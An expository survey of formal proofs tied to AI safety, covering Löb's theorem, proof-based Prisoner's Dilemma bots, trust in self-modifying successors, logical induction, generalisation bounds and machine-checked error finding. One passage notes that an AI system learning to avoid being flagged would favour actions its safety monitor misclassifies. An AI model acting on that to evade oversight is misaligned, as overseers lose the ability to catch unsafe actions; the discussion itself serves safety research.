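An agent that can read another agent's code can try to prove what the other will do before it acts. If both agents act on proofs, each has to reason about what the other can prove. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, settles many of these cases and also limits how far an agent can trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

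### Deriving Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns statements about proofs into statements of arithmetic. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence meaning "T proves A". Logicians call three facts about it the derivability conditions:

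- **D1:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3:** T proves □A → □□A.

D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of T. Neither condition means that A implies □A, since a true sentence may have no proof in T.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The sentence □A → A means only that A is true if T proves it, but when A is false, T can't prove even this without also proving A.

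The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1, applied to one half of step 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | D2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | D2 again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □A | Steps 4 and 5 |
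| 7 | □A → A | The theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □L → A | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Steps 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | D1, applied to step 9 |
| 11 | A | Steps 8 and 10 |

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let A be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □A → A means that T doesn't prove A, so it expresses T's consistency. If T proves □A → A, then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1.

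### FairBot and PrudentBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. But if the players are programs that read each other's code, a program can cooperate only with exact copies of itself. It does well against a copy, but it defects if the opponent's code has even an extra comment.

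*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a less fragile program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from FairBot's definition that A is true if and only if □A is. PA therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

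Most people expect the opposite, because each copy seems to be waiting for the other to move first. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked, and that all of them, like Critch himself, got the answer wrong at first.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs differ, for example because they are written in different programming languages. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each part, so PA also proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates.

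A program that defects exactly when it can prove that its opponent defects will defect against its own copy, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If D means "this program defects against its copy", then D is true if and only if □D is, so both copies defect by the same argument.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The extra axiom is needed for FairBot to pass it, because FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and only the consistency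 of PA rules that out.

Barasz and colleagues also checked their results with an ordinary computer program, which is possible because there is a mechanical way to work out such matches. The calculation goes through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence □A holds at a level if A holds at every lower level, so at level 0 every such sentence holds by default. In this table, C means cooperate and D means defect:

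| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The program's actual choice is the one that its row repeats from some level upwards. PA proves what is true at every level, and PA+1 proves what is true from level 1 upwards. In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" is true there by default. From level 1 upwards that sentence is false, because DefectBot defects at level 0. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not.

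### Assuming the conditions

The eleven steps above use only the diagonal lemma and D1 to D3, so a formal proof that assumes these is short. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) includes such a proof in Foundation, the pair's Lean library for mathematical logic. The library defines a "provability predicate" as any formula that satisfies D1, adds the other conditions as hypotheses where a theorem needs them, and derives both Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem. *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Popescu and Traytel, 2026) uses Isabelle to work out which conditions are enough to prove the incompleteness theorems for a logic that is only partly specified.

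These abstract theorems also apply to formulas that have nothing to do with proofs. One example is x = x, which is true of the code of every sentence and satisfies D1, D2 and D3. With this formula in place of provability, the second incompleteness theorem becomes the trivial fact that a consistent system doesn't prove a contradiction. A Lean proof of this version would be valid, but it would not establish Gödel's theorem.

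A subtler example is Rosser's version of provability, in which, roughly, A is provable if A has a proof and no proof with a smaller code number refutes A. If T is consistent, the same sentences are provable in this sense as in the ordinary one. Yet T can prove the corresponding consistency statement, because it has a proof that 0 ≠ 1 and can check the finitely many smaller numbers. Saitou and Noguchi have verified this in Lean too. Löb's theorem fails for Rosser's version, so the argument that two FairBots cooperate would fail if they used it. A reviewer therefore has to read how a formalisation defines provability, not just check that the definition picks out the right sentences.

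### Proving the conditions for arithmetic

To show that ordinary provability in arithmetic satisfies the conditions, an author has to define "valid proof" by a formula that uses only addition, multiplication and basic logic, and then show that T proves the necessary facts about this formula. D3 is especially hard work, because T has to prove a general fact about its own ability to check proofs. In a thesis on Löb's theorem, Bailitis mechanised much of this in Rocq for one definition of provability, but left D3 as further work. Bailitis turned to Isabelle for a complete proof of the theorem, because Paulson had already built a suitable definition there.

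Paulson's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013) contains the first machine-assisted proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Shankar had mechanised the first theorem in 1986. Paulson's proof replaces arithmetic with a theory of finite sets built up from the empty set. This simplifies the coding because it avoids developing multiplication and prime numbers inside the theory.

Saitou and Noguchi wanted a proof entirely within arithmetic. Writing it out directly would have meant working in a formal system defined inside Lean, and the second theorem would have needed a further system inside that one. They avoided most of this by using the completeness theorem of first-order logic. By that theorem, a sentence is provable from some axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. This let them use ordinary Lean mathematics to reason about an arbitrary structure satisfying a weak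 form of PA. Inside that structure, they coded finite sets by binary digits. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, with 1s in positions 0, 2 and 3 counting from the right, so it codes the set {0, 2, 3}.

By September 2024, the proofs of both incompleteness theorems were free of `sorry`, and none of the code was generated by AI. To Saitou and Noguchi's knowledge, nobody had previously mechanised the theorems fully within arithmetic. They also proved that PA satisfies the theorems' hypotheses, so the theorems aren't vacuous. According to its project page, *Foundation* also includes a proof that ZFC is consistent, relative to Lean's stronger logic.

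A gap remains for theories where a program can list the axioms but can't necessarily decide whether a given sentence is one of them. Foundation replaces such a theory with an equivalent one whose axioms are easier to recognise, then proves that the original can't prove the replacement's consistency. In a pen-and-paper proof, a logician would readily conclude that the original can't prove its own consistency either. In Lean, that step needs a proof, inside arithmetic, that the two theories are equivalent, and nobody had supplied one by the time of the paper.

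### Gödel–Löb logic

The level calculation for FairBot belongs to Gödel–Löb logic, or GL. GL treats □ as a basic symbol instead of defining it through code numbers. Its axioms and rules correspond to D1, D2, D3 and Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay proved that GL captures provability exactly, meaning that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi finished a Lean proof of Solovay's result in April 2025, and know of no earlier one in any proof assistant.

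The part of the theory that doesn't mention arithmetic was formalised earlier. In HOL Light, Maggesi and Perini Brogi proved that GL is complete for a class of finite models. In these models, no path returns to its starting point, and □A holds at a point if A holds at every point reachable from it. The levels in the table above form a simple example, a single chain. Completeness means that any formula GL can't prove fails in some finite model, so a program can settle questions about GL by a finite search. Saitou and Noguchi list automated solvers among the earlier mechanised work. Together with Solovay's theorem, completeness lets someone prove a fact about agents like FairBot in GL and transfer it to arithmetic.

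### FairBot in Agda

Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalised Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant that, like Lean, treats propositions as types. Their preprint, *Löb's Theorem*, dates from March 2016 and has three versions of the theorem for small languages defined inside Agda:

- In the shortest, Löb's theorem is a basic rule of the language. Twelve lines of code then show that the rule is consistent if Agda is, which isn't the same as deriving it.
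- The next takes about a hundred lines. It assumes that the language has self-referring sentences and derives the theorem from them.
- The last constructs the self-referring sentence from an operation that puts an expression in quotation marks, much as a program can be written to print its own source code.

The preprint also includes a proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, in a language with Löb's theorem built in. The formal statement has two hypotheses, □A → B and □B → A, and the conclusion "A and B". This is the two-program argument above, but the programs don't appear in it. Elsewhere in the preprint, Gross and colleagues define a general type of programs that play the game, including FairBot, but leave the proof that this version of FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise.

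The Agda result doesn't cover PrudentBot or the general theory of such agents. Foundation now has most of what that theory needs, including GL and its link to arithmetic. A formal version would have to define the agents, prove that each pair has a well-defined outcome, and check PrudentBot's two tests. That looks manageable, and it could begin with the four matches in the table.

### Proofs of limited length

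A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch's version of FairBot looks only at proofs of at most k characters, where k is a parameter. Suppose T proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem is that, if f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k, the theorem implies that the FairBots cooperate once k is large enough.

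The proof follows the eleven steps, but it must now keep track of proof length at every step. In D2, for instance, if A → B has a proof of a characters and A has one of b characters, then B has a proof of at most a + b + c characters, where c is a constant. The total has to stay within the limit, so notation matters. In the traditional notation for PA, the number k takes about k symbols to write, so mentioning k once would use up the whole limit. Critch therefore writes numbers in binary, where 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits.

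The 2026 workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, by Duclaux, Formenti and others, contains Lean proofs about nine programs that search for proofs of limited length. People wrote proofs by hand for the outcomes of all 45 possible matches, including each program against itself. The researchers also built an AI pipeline that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and tries to prove the outcomes in Lean. The pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. The researchers also used the outcomes to study the game of choosing which program to submit, and found many cooperative Nash equilibria that the original Prisoner's Dilemma lacks.

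The November paper by Duclaux and colleagues adds matches in which the programs see only part of each other. It compares the work with an earlier formalisation that has no limit on proof length. The outcomes that remain open all depend on whether a formal system can prove, in at most k characters, that a given false sentence has no proof of at most k characters.

A proof that listed every text to rule out would be impractically long, since with an alphabet of 50 characters and k = 1,000 there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of them. PrudentBot avoids the unlimited version of this problem by using PA+1, which adds the consistency of PA as an axiom.

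Anyone relying on the Lean results should check how they treat the bounded versions of D1 to D3. Deriving these for a particular proof system would be harder than what Foundation does for unbounded proofs, because it requires tracking the length of every proof. Foundation has made a start on bounded proofs with a sentence meaning roughly "this sentence has no proof with a code number below N". Unlike Gödel's original sentence, this one is provable, because the system can in principle check every number below N. But all its proofs have code numbers of at least N, so if N is large enough, nobody could write one down.

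### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI system takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the original system tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. T will have proved each of those actions safe, so the original system needs the step from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", which has the form □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that step only for actions it can already prove safe. The original system therefore can't approve the successor's proofs in general, and checking every future action in advance would defeat much of the purpose of building a successor.

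A system can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar tried to avoid this loss in HOL4. They distinguished outer HOL, the higher-order logic in which HOL4 users write proofs, from inner HOL, a formal model of that logic defined inside it. Their reflection principle lets a user conclude φ in outer HOL if φ is provable in inner HOL.

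The principle relies on a soundness theorem from earlier work, which shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. The new part is a program that builds a model in which each inner expression has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. For every expression it handles, the program produces a HOL4 theorem that the meanings match. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore holds in outer HOL.

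By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL can't prove all this without an extra assumption, because the case where φ is a contradiction would establish HOL's consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a type as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal, large enough to serve as a universe of sets for the model. With that assumption, the principle works even for a false φ, where it amounts to a proof that inner HOL doesn't prove φ.

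A proof in inner HOL can use the ordinary axioms, but it can't assume an inaccessible cardinal, as outer HOL does, and apply the same principle again. A user can let the inner proof assume one such cardinal, but outer HOL must then assume two, one larger than the other. In general, trusting proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1. The first system in a chain of successors would therefore have to fix the length of the chain in advance.

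Model polymorphism removes that limit by making the number of cardinals a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the mechanism that approves replacements. (If that mechanism always stayed the same, the designers could verify it once.) Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. The mechanism accepts v only with a proof of this statement:

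for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The current version can conclude Safe(t, v) from the existence of such a proof by assuming t + 1 cardinals. It needs one more cardinal than v, but it also has one more update ahead. For example, the first version assumes three cardinals to guarantee three updates, its successor assumes two to guarantee the remaining two, and so on down to zero. Every version can use the same rule, because the rule covers all values of t.

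Someone outside the system still has to believe that the cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it would be more than enough to assume a Mahlo cardinal exists, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study. For a designer who already trusts modern set theory, the risk of relying on these cardinals seems small compared with the other ways such a system could fail. The correctness proof of the Lean checker con-leche likewise rests on an assumption about set theory.

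The HOL4 implementation includes only the automation for proving these principles, about 1,800 lines of program and 1,000 lines of proof script. Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-replacing system for later. They contrast their method with Milawa, an earlier theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only what the old one could already prove, so a new checker may be faster but can't prove anything new. Under their approach, a new checker would only have to be sound, and could be stronger than the old one.

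### Probabilities instead of proofs

Two other lines of work from MIRI researchers let agents reason about themselves with probabilities. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. They must be set so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

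Suppose the market keeps pricing sentences of the form "this remote digit of π is 7" at 5 cents. If one in ten is true, a trader who buys 1,000 shares spends $50 and collects about $100. Such profits can't continue indefinitely in this market, so its prices approach 10 cents, even for digits nobody has had time to calculate.

A logical inductor can also gain some confidence that its own axioms are consistent. In the limit, it assigns probability close to 1 to statements that no proof up to a certain length derives a contradiction from the axioms, even when that length grows very quickly. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because a high probability isn't a proof. But the guarantee gives no useful bound on how long this takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

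The market's prices are set using Brouwer's theorem, which is already part of the Lean proof of Nash's theorem. Traders must respond continuously to prices so that the theorem can provide prices at which their combined trades can't make money that day. Anyone formalising logical induction could build on the Lean proof, but would also need to define the traders and show that a program can carry out the construction. Most of the later results, including those about the axioms' consistency, are proved by describing a trader who would get rich if the result were false. These could be formalised one at a time after the basic construction.

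Reflective oracles address a different problem, in which agents must predict one another exactly. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", even for programs that consult the oracle. Such a program could ask whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would then be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

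The proof that such oracles exist needs a stronger fixed-point theorem than Brouwer's, because the oracle must answer infinitely many questions and many answers are allowed when the probability is exactly p. A version for a fixed, finite list of questions would avoid the infinite part and be a more practical first proof in Lean.

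## Learning theory: guarantees about behaviour on new data

Unlike logical induction, whose guarantees hold only in the limit, statistical learning theory offers guarantees for a given amount of data. Its basic results are generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than it did on its training data. For example, if a monitor trained to flag dangerous actions by an AI system is wrong on 2% of its training examples, a generalisation bound limits how often it will be wrong on actions it has never seen.

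### The bound for a finite set of rules

Let H be a finite set of rules, each of which labels any action as safe or dangerous. Training picks one of them after seeing m labelled examples. A rule's training error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. If the old and new examples all come independently from the same probability distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in H satisfies

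true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Here |H| is the number of rules and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million rules, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the last term is √((13.8 + 4.6)/20,000), or about 0.03. With 99% confidence, the monitor's true error is then at most about 5%.

The proof is short. For a single rule chosen in advance, the true error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2mt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one rule in H is therefore at most |H|·e^(−2mt²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound.

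The factor |H| is necessary because training picks the rule after seeing the data. Suppose a million rules guess at random and there are only 20 examples. Each rule has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right, so there is a 61% chance that at least one has a perfect record, although its true error is 50%. With m = 20, the last term of the bound is 0.68, which is large enough to cover the gap between 0% and 50%.

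Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound of this kind in Rocq in 2019 and applied it to small neural networks, according to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025). The bound doesn't work well for large networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.03 would require about 12 billion examples. If the weights can be any real numbers, |H| is infinite and the bound is useless.

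### From finite to infinite sets

The usual way around this problem is to measure how well a set of functions can fit noise. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity R is how well the best-matching function in the set matches these signs, on average. If R is high, the set can fit almost anything, so a good fit to the real data is weak evidence that a function will do well on new data.

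Sonoda and colleagues proved the standard bound in Lean. If every function takes values between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no function's average on n training examples differs from its true mean by more than

2R + b·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

To get a bound on errors, one takes each function to be the loss of one rule.

A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector of weights and each vector of inputs have length at most 1, then R is at most 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap for the predictors' outputs is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, regardless of the number of weights. Extending this bound from outputs to losses requires another theorem, which the group has proved only for finite sets of predictors, according to its project page, auto-res' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's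 Entropy Integral*.

The proof of the general bound begins with symmetrisation. The true mean is unknown, so the proof replaces it with the average over a second, imaginary sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping an example in one with its counterpart in the other doesn't change any probabilities, and a coin flip can decide each swap. These coin flips become the random signs in R, and the largest gap is therefore at most 2R on average.

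McDiarmid's inequality then turns this average into a guarantee for a single training set. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, so the probability that this gap exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n/(2b²)). This gives the second term of the bound.

For many sets of functions, R is hard to calculate directly. Dudley's entropy integral bounds it using covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the set is within a distance ε of at least one of them. For example, 21^d points are enough to come within 0.1 of every point in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Dudley's method approximates each function in stages, from coarse to fine, and adds up each stage's contribution to the bound. That contribution depends on the logarithm of the covering number, which for the ball grows only in proportion to d.

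### Assumptions that textbooks leave out

These arguments use measure-theoretic probability, which covers both discrete and continuous data. Machine learning textbooks skip most of its details, but formalisation has shown that some of them matter.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier version of Lean to check one of the simplest results in the field. For example, a blood test measures the level of a protein, and a patient is ill exactly when that level is at or below an unknown threshold t. A scientist estimates t as the highest level among the ill patients in the training data.

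Two standard textbooks prove results of this kind by choosing an interval that ends at t and has probability exactly ε. If any training patient's test result falls in the interval, so does the estimate, and the error is at most ε. The probability that all n results miss the interval is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is tiny for large n. But the interval may not exist. Suppose the test returns only 0 or 1, each half the time, and t is 0.5. Every interval ending at t has probability 0 or 0.5, so none has probability 0.25. The argument assumes a continuous distribution, although the theorem is supposed to hold for any distribution. Both books later prove the theorem correctly by other means.

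The theorem printed in the paper by Tassarotti and colleagues also contains a slip. It requires n ≥ ln δ/ln(1 − ε) − 1 examples. For ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/4, this means one example should keep the error at or below 1/2 with probability 3/4. But if levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and t is 1, the actual probability is 1/2. Removing the "− 1" corrects the formula. The Lean code probably counts examples from 0, so its n means n + 1 examples.

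Another problem is that the largest gap may not have well-defined probabilities if the set of functions is too large to list, even as an infinite list. Sonoda and colleagues first proved their theorem for sets that can be listed. They then extended it to sets like the linear predictors, whose outputs change continuously with the weights. If the true means also change continuously, checking only the weights that are fractions gives the same largest gap. Sonoda and colleagues couldn't find the exact conditions stated together in any standard text.

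For rules that give yes-or-no answers, *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) proves in Lean that the usual argument needs a weaker condition than recent work had assumed. It also constructs a set of rules that meets only the weaker condition. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by using outer measure, which assigns a size to every set. Its Lean proof covers the paper's main upper and lower bounds but not an extension added later. This kind of gap seems very unlikely to affect a classifier that anyone would use, but a formal proof has to close it.

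Lean's conventions for undefined values create a more practical problem. In Mathlib, division by zero gives 0, the integral of a function with no finite integral is 0, and so is the least upper bound of a set of real numbers with no upper bound. If linear predictors can have weights of any size, the gap between training and true averages can be arbitrarily large, but in Lean the largest gap would be 0. A theorem could then appear to prove that the worst possible set of predictors generalises perfectly.

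*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) therefore adds hypotheses that textbooks usually omit. Its main theorem on least-squares regression requires certain largest values to be bounded and have finite averages, and a certain set of functions to be nonempty. These conditions hold in most applications, but anyone who uses the theorem in Lean has to prove them.

### How three groups built their libraries

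Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years building their library, mostly by hand. Early language models produced code for an older version of Lean. From mid-2025, models could help with routine work, such as converting between number types, but not with whole proofs.

Zhang and colleagues produced about 30,000 lines of Lean, with over 1,000 theorems and lemmas, in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. They describe the code as built from scratch, though Sonoda and colleagues say it started with a small amount of existing code, including some of theirs. It covers sharper bounds, which consider only functions close to the best one. People chose the proof strategies and split the theorems into lemmas, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the proofs. Claude Code proved about 15% of the results alone. For about 70%, people supplied a sketch or a complete written proof, and the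 remaining 15% needed closer human involvement.

Much of the difficulty lay in steps that a textbook covers in a phrase. The instructions for one task called for "a Fatou-type argument", meaning one based on Fatou's lemma about limits of integrals. Mathlib's version of the lemma requires functions that are never negative, but t log t, the function in this task, is negative between 0 and 1. The AI succeeded only with the fourth version of the instructions, which added a first step of shifting the function upwards to make it non-negative.

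People also found three false statements among the proof targets that the AI had missed in several rounds of checking. Unable to prove them, the AI kept reporting `sorry` and proposing larger rewrites until someone found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now treat a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

FormalSLT, the library with the vacuous theorem described earlier, relied more on automatic checks. *From Agents to Axioms* (2026) describes a run of just under 62 hours in May 2026, in which AI agents proposed 67 sets of changes, 60 of which were added to the library. The library then had 412 theorems and lemmas in 20,080 lines. Each set of changes had to compile and pass an audit of its axioms, but these checks can't catch a vacuous theorem.

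### Kosoy's prediction problem

Vanessa Kosoy works on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, which LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* lists among attempts to clear up basic confusions about agents. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) studies programs that guess each symbol in a sequence from the ones before it. The theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, eventually does as well as any computable predictor, but no computer can run it. Kosoy wants predictors that run quickly and have a proven limit on their mistakes.

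The limit depends on the complexity of the sequence, not on a probability distribution. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) presents Kosoy's complexity measures as possible practical substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

One measure of a sequence's complexity, called copying complexity, counts the starting symbols and copying rules needed to determine it. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence begins 0110100110010110. Counting positions from 0, the symbol at position i is 1 if i has an odd number of 1s in binary, and 0 otherwise. Doubling i only adds a 0 to its binary form, so position 2i has the same symbol as position i. Position 4i + 3 also copies position i, and position 4i + 1 copies position 2i + 1. The first two symbols and these three rules determine the whole sequence, so its copying complexity is at most 5,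 however long it is. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a polynomial-time predictor that makes O(C log n) mistakes on n symbols, where C is the copying complexity.

Another measure is the size of a program that builds the sequence by interleaving shorter ones, as abc and ABC give aAbBcC. No known fast predictor has a comparable guarantee for this measure. The existing predictor would have one if every sequence with a short interleaving program also had a copying description that was almost as short. Kosoy proved that the copying description is longer by a factor of at most about n^(1/3), and asked whether this bound was the best possible.

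Mayer (2026), in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, found that the right exponent is 1/4. The copying description is at most 2n^(1/4) times as long. For a trillion symbols, that lowers the maximum factor from about 45,000 to 2,000. Mayer also proved that the exponent can't be lower, because at every sufficiently large length some sequence comes close to it. The existing predictor's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to interleaving as hoped, though a different predictor might still work.

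AI systems found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper and wrote the Lean code, while Mayer chose the questions and directed the work. Using only the three standard axioms, Lean has checked every step of the paper's own argument except for one remark comparing other measures of complexity, which relies partly on published results. The Lean code also formalises a few results by others, and its proofs take any other published comparison they use as a hypothesis.

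The theorem about the exponent has a complete Lean proof, but the limit on the predictor's mistakes hasn't been formalised, so the theorem's implications for prediction also depend on Kosoy's written proof. Mayer compared the Lean definitions and the three main statements with the text.

### When the new data come from elsewhere

Unlike Kosoy's results, generalisation bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the blood test's true threshold is 50, and every patient at the hospital supplying the training data has a level between 30 and 40 or between 60 and 70. With 90 patients, the theorem guarantees, at 99% confidence, an error of at most 5%. The estimated threshold is at most 40.

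The scientist then takes the test to a clinic whose patients are at an earlier stage of the disease, with protein levels between 42 and 48. All of them are ill, but the test classifies them all as healthy. The theorem is still true, because it bounds only the error at the hospital. The link between protein and disease hasn't changed. Data from another million hospital patients wouldn't help, because none of them would have a level between 40 and 50.

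When the distribution changes less, the quantilizer bound limits how much the error can grow. If no case is more than ten times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, the error is at most ten times as large. This is the theorem `quantilizer_bound` with γ as the old distribution, Q as the new one, q = 0.1, and a cost of 1 for each case the rule gets wrong. The Lean version assumes finitely many cases. No such factor exists for the clinic, because levels between 42 and 48 never occurred at the hospital.

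A monitor for an AI system is closer to the clinic example than to the case of limited change. A new version of the system may take actions the old one never took, and a system that learns to avoid being flagged will favour actions the monitor misclassifies. Nobody can estimate from the training data how common such actions will become.

The assumption is also easy to miss in the code. Sonoda and colleagues build their training sets from independent draws from one distribution, so the assumption is part of the construction and isn't listed as a named hypothesis.

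Some newer theorems give weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions. FormalSLT now includes bounds for data that depend on earlier data. One example bounds a predictor's average squared error at 0.073 over 8,224 observations. According to the library's documentation, however, its result for adaptive data concerns the risk during monitoring, "not stationary or future deployment risk".

Kosoy's guarantees hold for every sequence, including one whose pattern changes halfway through. The change makes the sequence more complex, so the limit on mistakes is higher, but it still holds. For safety, though, the timing of the mistakes can matter a great deal. A limit of 100 mistakes in a million predictions would allow all 100 to come immediately after the change.

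## Errors that formal checking has found

Formal checking sometimes shows that a published proof is wrong. If the theorem itself is false, everyone who relied on it has to recheck their work. If the proof only skips an easy case, adding one sentence may fix it.

### Four kinds of error

She and Wang distribute KAPPA, their set of AI agents for checking statistics papers in Lean, with a two-lemma demonstration. The second lemma claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x. The printed proof relies on x and x − 1 always having the same sign, which would make their product, x² − x, at least 0. The agent working on the proof could not justify this step and stopped there. Another agent then wrote the lemma in Lean as printed and refuted it at x = 1/2. A shortened, uncompiled version of the refutation is:

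```lean
theorem lemma2_false : ¬ (∀ x : ℝ, x ≤ x ^ 2) := by
  intro h
  have half := h (1 / 2)
  norm_num at half
```

The first tactic assumes the lemma, and the next line applies it to 1/2, which gives 1/2 ≤ 1/4. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic and finds the contradiction.

Small changes to this lemma produce other common errors:

| Kind of error | Example | What the authors have to change |
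|---|---|---|
| False theorem | x² ≥ x for every real x | The theorem and whatever relies on it |
| Missing hypothesis | The same lemma, in a paper that only ever uses it for x ≥ 1 | Add the condition x ≥ 1 and check that each use meets it |
| Broken proof of a true theorem | x² + 1 ≥ x for every real x, "because x² ≥ x" | The proof |
| Uncovered case | x² ≥ x for every natural number x, proved by dividing both sides by x | Add a sentence about x = 0 |

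A theorem with a missing hypothesis is false as printed, so whether to call it false or incomplete depends on what its authors meant. KAPPA has separate labels for false theorems, missing hypotheses and ambiguous wording. For example, one of She and Wang's test papers claims that p(1 − p)/n is positive for every p in "the unit interval", which is true only if the interval excludes 0 and 1.

### Three published papers, checked blind

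She and Wang chose three published statistics papers whose authors later publicly corrected a proof, and gave KAPPA the uncorrected versions. The agents had no internet access. Before each run, She and Wang wrote down the verdict a correct check should give for every result.

KAPPA follows the printed argument step by step. A system that accepted any proof could prove a true theorem in a different way and miss an error in the printed argument.

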